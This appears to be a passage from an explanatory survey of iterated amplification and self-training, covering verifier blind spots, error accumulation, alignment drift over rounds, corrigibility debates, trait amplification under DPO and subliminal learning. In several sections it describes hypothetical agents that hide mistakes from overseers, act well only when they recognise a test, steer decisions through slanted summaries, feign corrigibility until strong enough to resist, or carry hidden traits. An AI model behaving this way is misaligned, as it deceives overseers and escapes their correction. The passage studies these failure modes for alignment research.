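With Zhang's answer-only filter, the GSM8K score peaked at 86.6% in round three and was 85.8% in round five. That 0.8-point drop is within the variation between tests, so the model may have stopped improving. Without a filter, the score fell by almost nine points after round one, which is much too large a drop for that variation to explain and suggests that errors were accumulating.

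Progress can stop even when every training example is correct. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write short programs that edit text such as names and dates. The model saw two examples of each edit, and an exact checker ran its programs on examples the model hadn't seen. Only programs that passed went into the training data, so essentially no incorrect programs got in.

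Strozzi did four runs of two rounds each and tested each model on 200 easy and 200 hard tasks. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts passed. On the easy tasks, the average gain was 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard tasks, it was 5.1 and then 2.8. One of the four runs did worse on the easy tasks after the second round, so the true average gain on them in that round may well have been zero.

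More attempts showed where the gains came from. In the run for which Strozzi gives full results, the two models solved these shares of the tasks:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Original model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The original model outperformed the trained one at 64 attempts in all four runs. Training had made solutions the model could already produce more common, at the expense of rarer ones. This resembles the loss of rare warnings in model collapse, except that here the judge was exact and the lost answers were correct. A filter that keeps wrong answers out of the training data can't restore correct answers that the model no longer gives.

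A plateau and accumulating error call for different remedies. A better judge won't help a model that can't find any more solutions. More varied attempts or amplification might, since H can split a question that the agent can't answer directly. If errors are accumulating, extra attempts could make things worse by giving the judge more wrong answers to accept.

Developers therefore need to check the labels as well as the scores, because scores can keep rising while the labels get worse, as they did in R-Zero. In the worked example with 40 undetected mistakes, the delivered error instead plateaus at 4%. This plateau comes from mistakes the judge can't detect, so a better judge would lower it.

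### A lenient check and a strict one

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict check with a lenient one on the same task, in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video game projects from short descriptions. The strict check required the project to launch in a game engine without errors. The lenient check only required the engine to open the project and close again, which it often did even when the code was broken.

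The lenient check accepted 887 of the first 888 projects, but only 73 of those launched without errors. It therefore accepted 814 of the 815 projects that failed the strict check, a blind-spot rate of 99.9%.

With the strict check, the share of projects that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and then 42.2% over three rounds, tested on 25 descriptions from types of game that the model hadn't trained on. Three further training runs gave similar results, averaging 43.7% after round three. When the researchers used the lenient check for one round with the same number of examples, the rate was 8.6%, no better than the starting rate.

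Unlike Strozzi's model, this one didn't lose solutions when it had more attempts. With 32 attempts per description, the share of descriptions for which at least one project launched rose from 84% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues cite Strozzi's result but don't repeat the experiment. The tasks are very different, and Strozzi gave the models up to 64 attempts.

The strict check has a blind spot of its own, because a project can launch and still be the wrong game. The researchers asked another language model, which played no part in training, whether the projects followed their descriptions. Its judgements give a rough picture of what the launch check missed:

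| Round | Launched | Launched and followed the description | Share of launched projects that didn't follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 43% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 7.4% | 46% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 12.4% | 60% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 14.4% | 66% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming they describe comparable samples of projects. By this measure, the model got better at making the games people had asked for, and the loop was worth running. But the launch rate rose almost fivefold while the rate of correct games rose less than threefold, so failures the check couldn't detect made up a growing share of what it accepted. This is the same pattern as in the worked example, but in a real model, though the second judge may also be wrong.

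Zhou and colleagues also measured how each kind of judging mistake affects accuracy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions to programming problems and kept the number of examples fixed. When they replaced a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones, accuracy on new problems fell by 1.58 percentage points. When they withheld three quarters of the correct solutions and filled their places from the rest, accuracy fell by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a related test with 23 training runs and 470 problems, the gain from training was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. The gain was 7.4 points with fully correct data and 3.6 points with half-correct data.

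A judge choosing training examples should therefore reject an answer when in doubt, as long as the agent can supply others. This holds only if every kind of question keeps some correct examples, which the researchers ensured in their test. If H rejected all correct answers to 63-move questions because they looked unusual, the agent would never learn to answer them. When the judge's verdict instead serves as a reward, wrongly rejecting a correct answer trains the model away from it. In the researchers' experiments with rewards, this seemed to do at least as much harm as accepting wrong answers.

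Developers can also make the agent less dependent on the accepted answer. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation with a slowly changing average of the student's earlier versions as the teacher. Only the teacher was given the answer, which it could use as a hint or ignore if it didn't fit. When 75% of the answers were wrong, a model trained this way scored 1.9 points lower on a general knowledge test than it did with unaltered answers. For a model trained to imitate the answers directly, the drop was 5.7 points, which put it below its score before training. Sick and colleagues normally discard answers that the model can't reproduce when they reword the question, but they acknowledge that mistakes the model makes consistently still get through.

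The experiments by Rajput, Zhang, Strozzi and Zhou are all recent, and none of the four papers replicates another. The original researchers did the repeat runs themselves. Because the experiments used different tasks and models, their shared finding that the judge matters is more secure than any particular number.

### Recursing only where a judge has doubts

One proposal uses a judge to decide when to trust distillation. The agent answers a question in one step, and H uses the answer if the judge accepts it. Otherwise, H discards the answer, splits the question, and treats each subquestion the same way. Evans and colleagues describe a simple version in which the agent judges its answer by its own confidence, and H splits the question only once if that confidence is low.

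In the box problem, suppose the agent is wrong on 10% of questions at every depth. The judge has a blind-spot rate of 20% and also doubts 5% of right answers. It then accepts a wrong answer to 2% of questions and doubts the answers to 12.5%, made up of 8% that are wrong and 4.5% that are right. If x is the final error and H needs two subanswers for each doubted question,

x ≤ 2% + 12.5% × 2x

so x is at most about 2.7%, however deep the question. On average, H makes only 1.33 calls to the agent per question, compared with about a billion readings of slips for the full tree at depth 30. These figures assume that doubts don't cluster, so that the judge is no more likely to doubt the subquestions of a doubted question than any others.

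The number of calls stays small only if each question leads to less than one doubted subquestion on average. With two subquestions per question, the judge must doubt fewer than half of the answers. At GPT-4.1's rejection rate of 46%, H would make an average of 12.5 calls per question. With three subquestions at the same rate, the average would grow with every level and pass 50,000 at depth 30. A judge strict enough to catch most mistakes can therefore bring back much of the computation that distillation was meant to save.

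Developers can also train the next agent on these answers. With a distillation gap of 1%, the agent's error would fall from 10% to 3.7%, then 1.9% and 1.4%, and settle at about 1.3%. But this requires the judge's blind-spot rate, β, to stay at 20%. In the worked example, it rose to 67% in three rounds because training removed the mistakes the judge could detect.

Ordinary amplification can correct an agent's wrong answers without H having to notice them, because H works out every answer afresh. With recursion only on doubt, H corrects a wrong answer only if the judge flags it. A judge that relied on the agent's own estimates, as KataGo's search did, might not flag the error.

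H could also split a random share of the accepted questions. Suppose the judge accepts 840 answers, 40 of them wrong. Splitting 10% of the 840 questions would expose about four mistakes if the subanswers are right. This would warn developers that the judge has a blind spot, but it would leave most of the mistakes in place. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, random checks on 40% of items reduced the final error only from 25% to 22%, because many of the checks were on answers that the judge could already assess. Using four judges with different blind spots reduced it to 14% but required four times as much judging.

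Those random checks used the true answers, whereas H would compare the agent's direct answer with one built from its subanswers. If both contain the same mistake, they agree, and H won't detect it.

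## Whether an agent's intentions drift over rounds

The checks described so far work against an agent that tries to give the right answer and sometimes fails. An agent with an error of intention pursues something its overseer doesn't want. Unlike the first agent, it may choose which 63-move questions to get wrong and try to keep H from finding the mistakes.

These errors can be so rare that random tests miss them, as with the failures on 63-move questions. They can also stay hidden however large the test is, if the agent behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being tested.

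Drifted intentions can also damage the checking, because H relies on the agent's help to check. Suppose H needs two subanswers per question and, with honest help, catches and repairs 80% of the wrong ones. The error multiplier L is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so old errors shrink every round. If the agent starts giving H misleading explanations and H catches only 40%, L becomes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and old errors grow, even if the agent's answers are no worse before H checks them.

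### The argument by induction

Call an agent aligned if it tries, as well as it can, to do what its overseer wants. An aligned agent may still be incompetent. The hope that iterated amplification produces aligned agents rests on three premises:

1. The first agent, A_0, is aligned.
2. If A_n is aligned, so is the amplified system built from it, Amplify(H, A_n).
3. If Amplify(H, A_n) is aligned, so is A_(n+1), the agent trained to reproduce its answers.

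Together they make A_1 aligned, then A_2, and so on for any number of rounds.

The premise about the first agent seems easy to satisfy if A_0 answers at random, because such an agent has no aims. If developers instead start from an existing language model, A_0 has whatever tendencies that model has. H also has to be trying to help, because a fanatic in H's place would pass on that fanaticism.

The premise about amplification is plausible when H can follow what the helpers are doing, but less so when the helpers know far more than H and decide what H gets to read.

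The premise about distillation is hard to test because training compares answers, and two agents with different aims can give the same answers to every training question. One might recommend a good transit plan because it is good, and the other because H will approve it. Their answers would differ only on questions where a bad plan would also win H's approval.

### When each round preserves alignment only approximately

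The inductive argument that the agent stays aligned requires each round to preserve alignment exactly, but no distillation is exact. Suppose an aligned agent has a 99.9% chance of staying aligned in each round and never regains alignment once it loses it. The chance that it is still aligned is 90.5% after 100 rounds and 37% after 1,000. Smaller rounds don't necessarily help, because if developers halve the risk per round but need twice as many rounds, the total risk stays about the same.

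The outcome is very different if the agent can regain alignment after losing it. With the same 0.1% risk of losing it and a 10% chance of regaining it each round, the chance that the agent is misaligned settles at about 1%.

Alignment could also weaken gradually. Suppose each round moves the agent's aims by one unit. If every move goes in the same direction, the aims are 100 units from H's after 100 rounds. If the directions are random, the distance is typically about 10 units and keeps growing. If each round first removes 20% of the existing distance, the distance never exceeds 5 units. Much of the debate is about whether anything makes this kind of correction.

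A constant flaw can also become more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable. A forum commenter imagined an AI system whose only flaw is that it doesn't care how much energy it uses, and whose consumption rises tenfold with each improvement. If it starts at one watt, nobody notices for several rounds, but after ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts.

### Alignment at a new level of power

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. For example, a spam filter is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, but that tells you little about how it would behave if it could.

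Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that the nth agent attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among. He accepts that some process could probably keep the next agent aligned on T[n] with P[n]. But developers build the next agent to do more, so they need it to be aligned on T[n+1] with P[n+1]. For example, an agent that estimates ridership and also decides which estimates H sees has many more ways to influence a transit plan than one that only estimates ridership, and developers never tested in earlier rounds how it would use them.

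He was especially worried about the agents that summarise information for H. They could push H toward almost any decision through their choice of wording, without saying anything false. They wouldn't need to conspire, because copies with the same bias would all push H in the same direction.

Such a bias could develop without anyone intending it. For example, H might ask several copies for a plan and stop as soon as one offers a plan H likes. Distillation would then favour whatever produces acceptable plans fastest. Armstrong guessed that a few rounds of this could produce agents that are very good at manipulating H. By then H would have trouble fixing the problem, because the tools for finding it would have the same fault. An overseer in an early round who distrusts the people in charge of later rounds might also train the agent to steer them.

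Armstrong concluded that the rounds amount to "a random walk in the space of minds", with each step judged by an imperfect local test. He saw no reason to expect a good result without a clear description of where the process should end up.

Christiano replied with a stronger definition of alignment. Under it, an aligned agent must avoid harmful actions and also judge the next agent in a way that preserves alignment, including the next agent's ability to judge its own successor. Armstrong agreed that such a property would pass from round to round, but he found it much harder to believe that a human or an early agent has it. He also suspected that any property simple enough to pass on reliably would be too narrow to guarantee good behaviour.

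The stronger definition fixes the logic of the induction but makes the premises harder to verify. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) invited evidence that his approach would fail. One commenter replied that alignment depends on what an agent does in extreme situations, which developers can't easily test even in the first round. Christiano answered that he mainly wanted the agent to remain willing to accept correction in such situations. He thought this willingness was probably easy enough to learn, though this was far from certain, and he was less confident that known techniques could prevent catastrophic failures on unfamiliar inputs.

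### Building an aligned whole from imperfect imitations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in 2018. If a large group of kind, honest people each follow simple written rules for changing symbols on paper, together they could be running a computer program that none of them understands. Their good intentions don't affect what the program does, because nobody can see which symbol changes lead to harm. An amplified system might work the same way if each helper handles a tiny piece of a problem and no one understands the whole.

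Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He said that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, which are processes that search for whatever scores well, even if it does so for bad reasons. His aim was to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. H's habit of stopping at the first likeable plan would be one such pressure. H therefore has the difficult task of finding good plans among many candidates without selecting for plans that merely sound good.

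Yudkowsky also doubted that an imperfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy. A perfect imitation would be as trustworthy as the person, which he considered the most interesting idea in the proposal. An imperfect one is probably safe if it behaves exactly like the person but slightly less intelligently, but if people merely can't tell it apart from the person, it could differ in any way they fail to notice.

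He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Developers can easily check that it solves them, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out radio signals. A low distillation gap doesn't rule out such behavior, because it limits how often the agent departs from its teacher on the training mix but gives little information about how harmful those departures are.

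Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He proposed giving a more capable overseer access to the agent's internal workings, so it could recognise hidden side effects. Developers would also search for inputs that make the agent behave badly. He regarded both as hard unsolved problems, and said that if either proved impossible he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

The more capable overseer here is the amplified system, made up of H and copies of the current agent. It can detect the next agent's hidden aims only if those copies report honestly. Christiano's reply is therefore consistent with the induction, but it offers no protection once the induction has failed in some round.

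### Corrigibility and self-correction

Christiano expects errors of intention to shrink mainly because of *corrigibility*. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and correct mistakes in it, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control. A corrigible agent turns off when H presses the off button because H wants it to.

Most agents with goals have reason to build successors that share those goals. If an agent cares too much about finishing a transit line quickly, so will any successor it builds to share its goals. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to share H's preferences. It may also be wrong about how much speed matters to H, but it knows that H would want this mistake corrected, so it tells H how it ranked the plans and where it was unsure, and accepts the correction.

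If this works, the agent's aims don't have to be exactly right at the start. Christiano compares the range of acceptable starting points to a broad basin whose sides all slope toward good outcomes. In the earlier example, suppose each round removes 20% of the agent's distance from H's aims and then adds one unit of new error, but correction works only up to a distance of 8. An agent at 7 moves to 6.6, then to about 6.3, and approaches 5. An agent at 9 gets no correction and moves to 10, then 11. An agent that has settled at 5 leaves the basin only if a single round adds more than 4 units.

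*Corrigibility* warns that an agent may accept correction only because doing so serves its own long-term goals. If those goals differ even slightly from the overseer's, the two can become adversaries and stop cooperating. Christiano wants an agent that responds directly to what H wants now, including H's wish to be able to correct it.

He thinks this is fairly easy to learn. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people object to deception, and recognising a deceptive plan should be easier than inventing one. More capable agents should predict such objections better. But an agent can correctly predict that H would object and still ignore the objection, or use the prediction to avoid it by hiding its plan. One participant in these discussions suspected that the broad basin contains agents that only seem corrigible and stop cooperating once they are strong enough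 to resist.

### What the agent has to notice

Before a flaw in the agent can shrink, the agent has to notice that it may be doing something H doesn't want and describe this in a way H understands. H then has to agree that it is a flaw, and the next round of training has to remove it.

Caring too much about construction speed doesn't interfere with any of these steps. But suppose the agent mistakenly believes that H wants short, confident summaries, so it leaves out its doubts. H then sees nothing to correct, approves the summaries, and trains the next agent to write more of them. Or suppose the agent doesn't count leaving out an unwelcome fact as deception. If H asks whether it has deceived anyone, it sincerely answers no. Asking other copies of the agent doesn't help, because they have the same idea of deception.

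The claim that small errors shrink can be true of most flaws but false of those that affect H's ability to notice flaws. Suppose each round adds one unit of new flaws, of which 90% are noticeable. Each round also repairs half of the noticeable flaws left from earlier rounds and none of the unnoticeable ones. The noticeable flaws settle at 1.8 units. The unnoticeable flaws grow by 0.1 units a round, pass the noticeable ones after 18 rounds, and reach 10 units after 100. A flaw that makes H worse at noticing flaws would also reduce the repair rate for all the others.

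A forum commenter compared a corrigible agent to a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. The engineers can recover from many bad uploads as long as the probe can still receive new ones. But if they accidentally upload software that doesn't respond to radio signals, they can't correct it, however small the mistake was.

Christiano accepts part of this. *Corrigibility* grants that an agent that learned to be corrigible can still fail on unusual inputs, like any other learned system. In a comment under Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely or found a training method that would ensure it. Some later writers accept that the basin exists but doubt that training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences would put it there.

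### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, asked in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) whether an agent could learn corrigibility from H at all. The post concerns versions of amplification in which each overseer sees only a small piece of the problem. This restriction is meant to improve safety, because a short input has less room for something that manipulates the person reading it.

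Dai compared this with translation. Good translators can use much of their knowledge only when they read a whole sentence in context, so nobody can use it if the sentence is handed out a word at a time. He thought people's sense of what it means to help someone might work the same way. If so, an overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally, miss ambiguities, and lack the judgement to balance what a person asked for against what they need.

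Christiano had suggested that, for translation, the system could learn the missing knowledge from outside sources such as books and experts. Dai replied that this leads back to the same difficulty. If the system asks people large questions, it may manipulate them and learn from the distorted answers, but small questions alone won't give it all the knowledge it needs. He also wondered what amplification would add if the overseers contributed only literal steps and the real understanding came from elsewhere.

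Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "corrigible". Christiano meant an agent that helps as well as it can, and Dai agreed that he had read the term as requiring much more skill. By Christiano's definition, a literal-minded agent can have the right intentions from the start and get better at understanding people as amplification adds skill. This answers the worry that early agents are too clumsy to be corrigible, but it doesn't show that they can recognise subtle manipulation, which takes the kind of judgement that splitting a task may destroy.

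Christiano awarded $5,000 of the *Prize for probable problems* to Dai's post and the discussion around it. He awarded another $3,000 to a comment by Eric Langlois, who pointed out that a system of small, limited steps can usually carry out any computation. A hostile input might therefore make the whole system run a harmful program without misleading any single overseer, and the limited view that protects each overseer would make the program harder to spot.

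Before the contest, Christiano had listed similar problems himself: corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or less tolerant of errors than he hoped, and amplification might fail to preserve it. Dai, in a comment under *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, also conceded that the tolerance of errors might be an illusion.

### Where an all-or-nothing failure would come from

Christiano's voting scheme assumes that each agent is either good or bad, whatever the question. The basin makes this simplification reasonable, because if small flaws correct themselves, only an agent that has left the basin matters.

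Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked how such a failure could arise. A trained network's behaviour depends on its input, so you would expect it to fail almost every time on some inputs, and a vote makes failure more likely on those inputs. If developers instead managed to give each agent only inputs that it handles safely, he saw no reason for it to fail at all, so the vote would have nothing to correct.

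Random word choice is one possible source of drift. An unlikely word early in an answer could lead the agent into harmful reasoning that it would normally avoid. Different copies of the agent would do this on different occasions, so a vote among them could help.

An unlucky training run could also give an agent bad aims that affect everything it does. This fits the all-or-nothing description, but every copy of that agent has the same aims, so a vote among copies changes nothing. For a vote to help, developers would have to train the voting agents separately, and any failures in their training would have to have different causes.

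### Traits in models trained on their own outputs

These arguments date mostly from 2017 and 2018 and rest on thought experiments. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested a related question on language models. They gave a model a trait, trained the next model on its outputs, and repeated this to see whether the trait grew. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.)

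The researchers used seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, effusive style ("bliss"). A model with the "misalignment" trait gave harmful advice, such as telling someone to put a whole bonus into a single technology start-up. Another language model rated answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as having grown if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

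Most of the experiments used plain imitation. Each cycle started from the original model, so the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the text. Other experiments used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The latest model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones.

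| Training method | Where each cycle starts | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Original model | Usually held steady or faded |
| Imitating free-form documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Latest model | Often grew, sometimes to an extreme |
| DPO | Original model | Mostly didn't grow |

Traits did not grow reliably when models were trained to imitate chat answers. The lucky trait grew in one model that started from 24 examples and produced 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but it almost vanished by the sixth cycle with 26 starting examples. When Roe and colleagues repeated one of the successful runs ten times from the same first model, changing only the random choices, the trait never grew as it had before. Sycophancy grew as it had before in five of ten repeats. With more data per cycle, traits held steady, in one case for 20 cycles.

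Growth also tended to degrade the model's writing. The lucky model ended up writing little except strings of emojis. Models trained with DPO came to write much shorter sentences but remained more coherent, so developers might be slower to notice the change.

DPO can compound a trait because each cycle pushes the model further from the original in the same direction. If every cycle adds 5 points to a trait's score, ten cycles raise it by 50 points when each starts from the latest model, but by only 5 when each starts from the original. DPO penalizes moving too far from a reference model, but the researchers used the model at the start of each cycle as the reference, so the penalty didn't limit the total drift. Training by imitation from the latest model didn't produce the same growth, which suggests that the growth also depends on training the model to prefer the latest model's answers.

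The imitation results are mildly reassuring for iterated amplification. Training a new agent on the amplified system's answers resembles the imitation runs, in which traits showed no general tendency to grow stronger over rounds. But copying might also weaken a desirable trait, such as corrigibility that developers have added to a model. The experiments didn't test this.

The DPO results are more worrying because many applications of amplification may need a reward instead of answers to imitate. If H's approval supplies the reward, and H slightly prefers agreeable answers, each round could make the agent more agreeable. Starting each round from the original model would limit this, but the agent would have to relearn everything else each time. In the 2018 experiments, one network continued training throughout.

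Both comparisons are loose. The teacher in these experiments was a single model, with no H to split questions or object to an answer, and the preferences automatically favoured the latest model. An amplified system could weaken a trait if H notices it, or strengthen it if several helpers push H the same way. The traits were also easy to see, and the researchers used small datasets and models from only two families. The tests measured average behaviour on a few ordinary questions, so they can't show whether a concealed aim would survive.

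H's mistakes may also change what the agent tries to do, as well as what it gets right. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more broadly. Ordinary wrong labels might have a similar effect. But the effect may depend on the harm that insecure code does to its users, in which case a wrong box number might not cause it.

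### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A judge can reject answers that openly show a bad trait, but answers that look harmless may also transmit one. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and examines when the effect occurs.

Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love cats, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student on the rest without showing it the instruction. Afterwards, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often. They found strong effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistent ones in open models.

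Nief and colleagues found that in open models the effect depends heavily on the training method. They used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it. The addition's size depends on a setting called the rank. At very low or very high ranks the effect was usually weak, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before each conversation. These are the shares of answers that mentioned a wolf after the teacher had received an instruction to love wolves, compared with 8.9% before training:

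| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 1.0% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 61.0% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The student seems to attach the preference to words that appeared in every training example. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers switched off the trained addition at the word "Qwen" and left it on everywhere else. A test that uses the wrong prompt could therefore miss this kind of hidden trait, although developers could look for it by varying the prompt.

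These results make subliminal learning look less like a general law of distillation. Developers who train the whole network in each round may face little risk from it, at least if the results from a few small open models hold for other models. But Nief and colleagues couldn't examine OpenAI's models, where the effect was strongest, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. They also searched only for the word "wolf", so they missed related answers such as "wolverine", which models trained this way often gave.

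An amplified teacher may be less likely to pass on a hidden trait than the teachers in these experiments. If H writes each final answer in their own words, few of the agent's peculiarities will reach the training data. Box questions also leave almost no room for a hidden signal, because each has only one right answer, whereas a list of random numbers can continue in countless ways. A long report on a transit plan leaves plenty of room, especially if H copies passages from the agent or if a model that imitates H writes the report. None of these studies tested a teacher of that kind. If a trait did pass through such reports, H couldn't find it by checking each one for bad advice, because every sentence could be true and useful.
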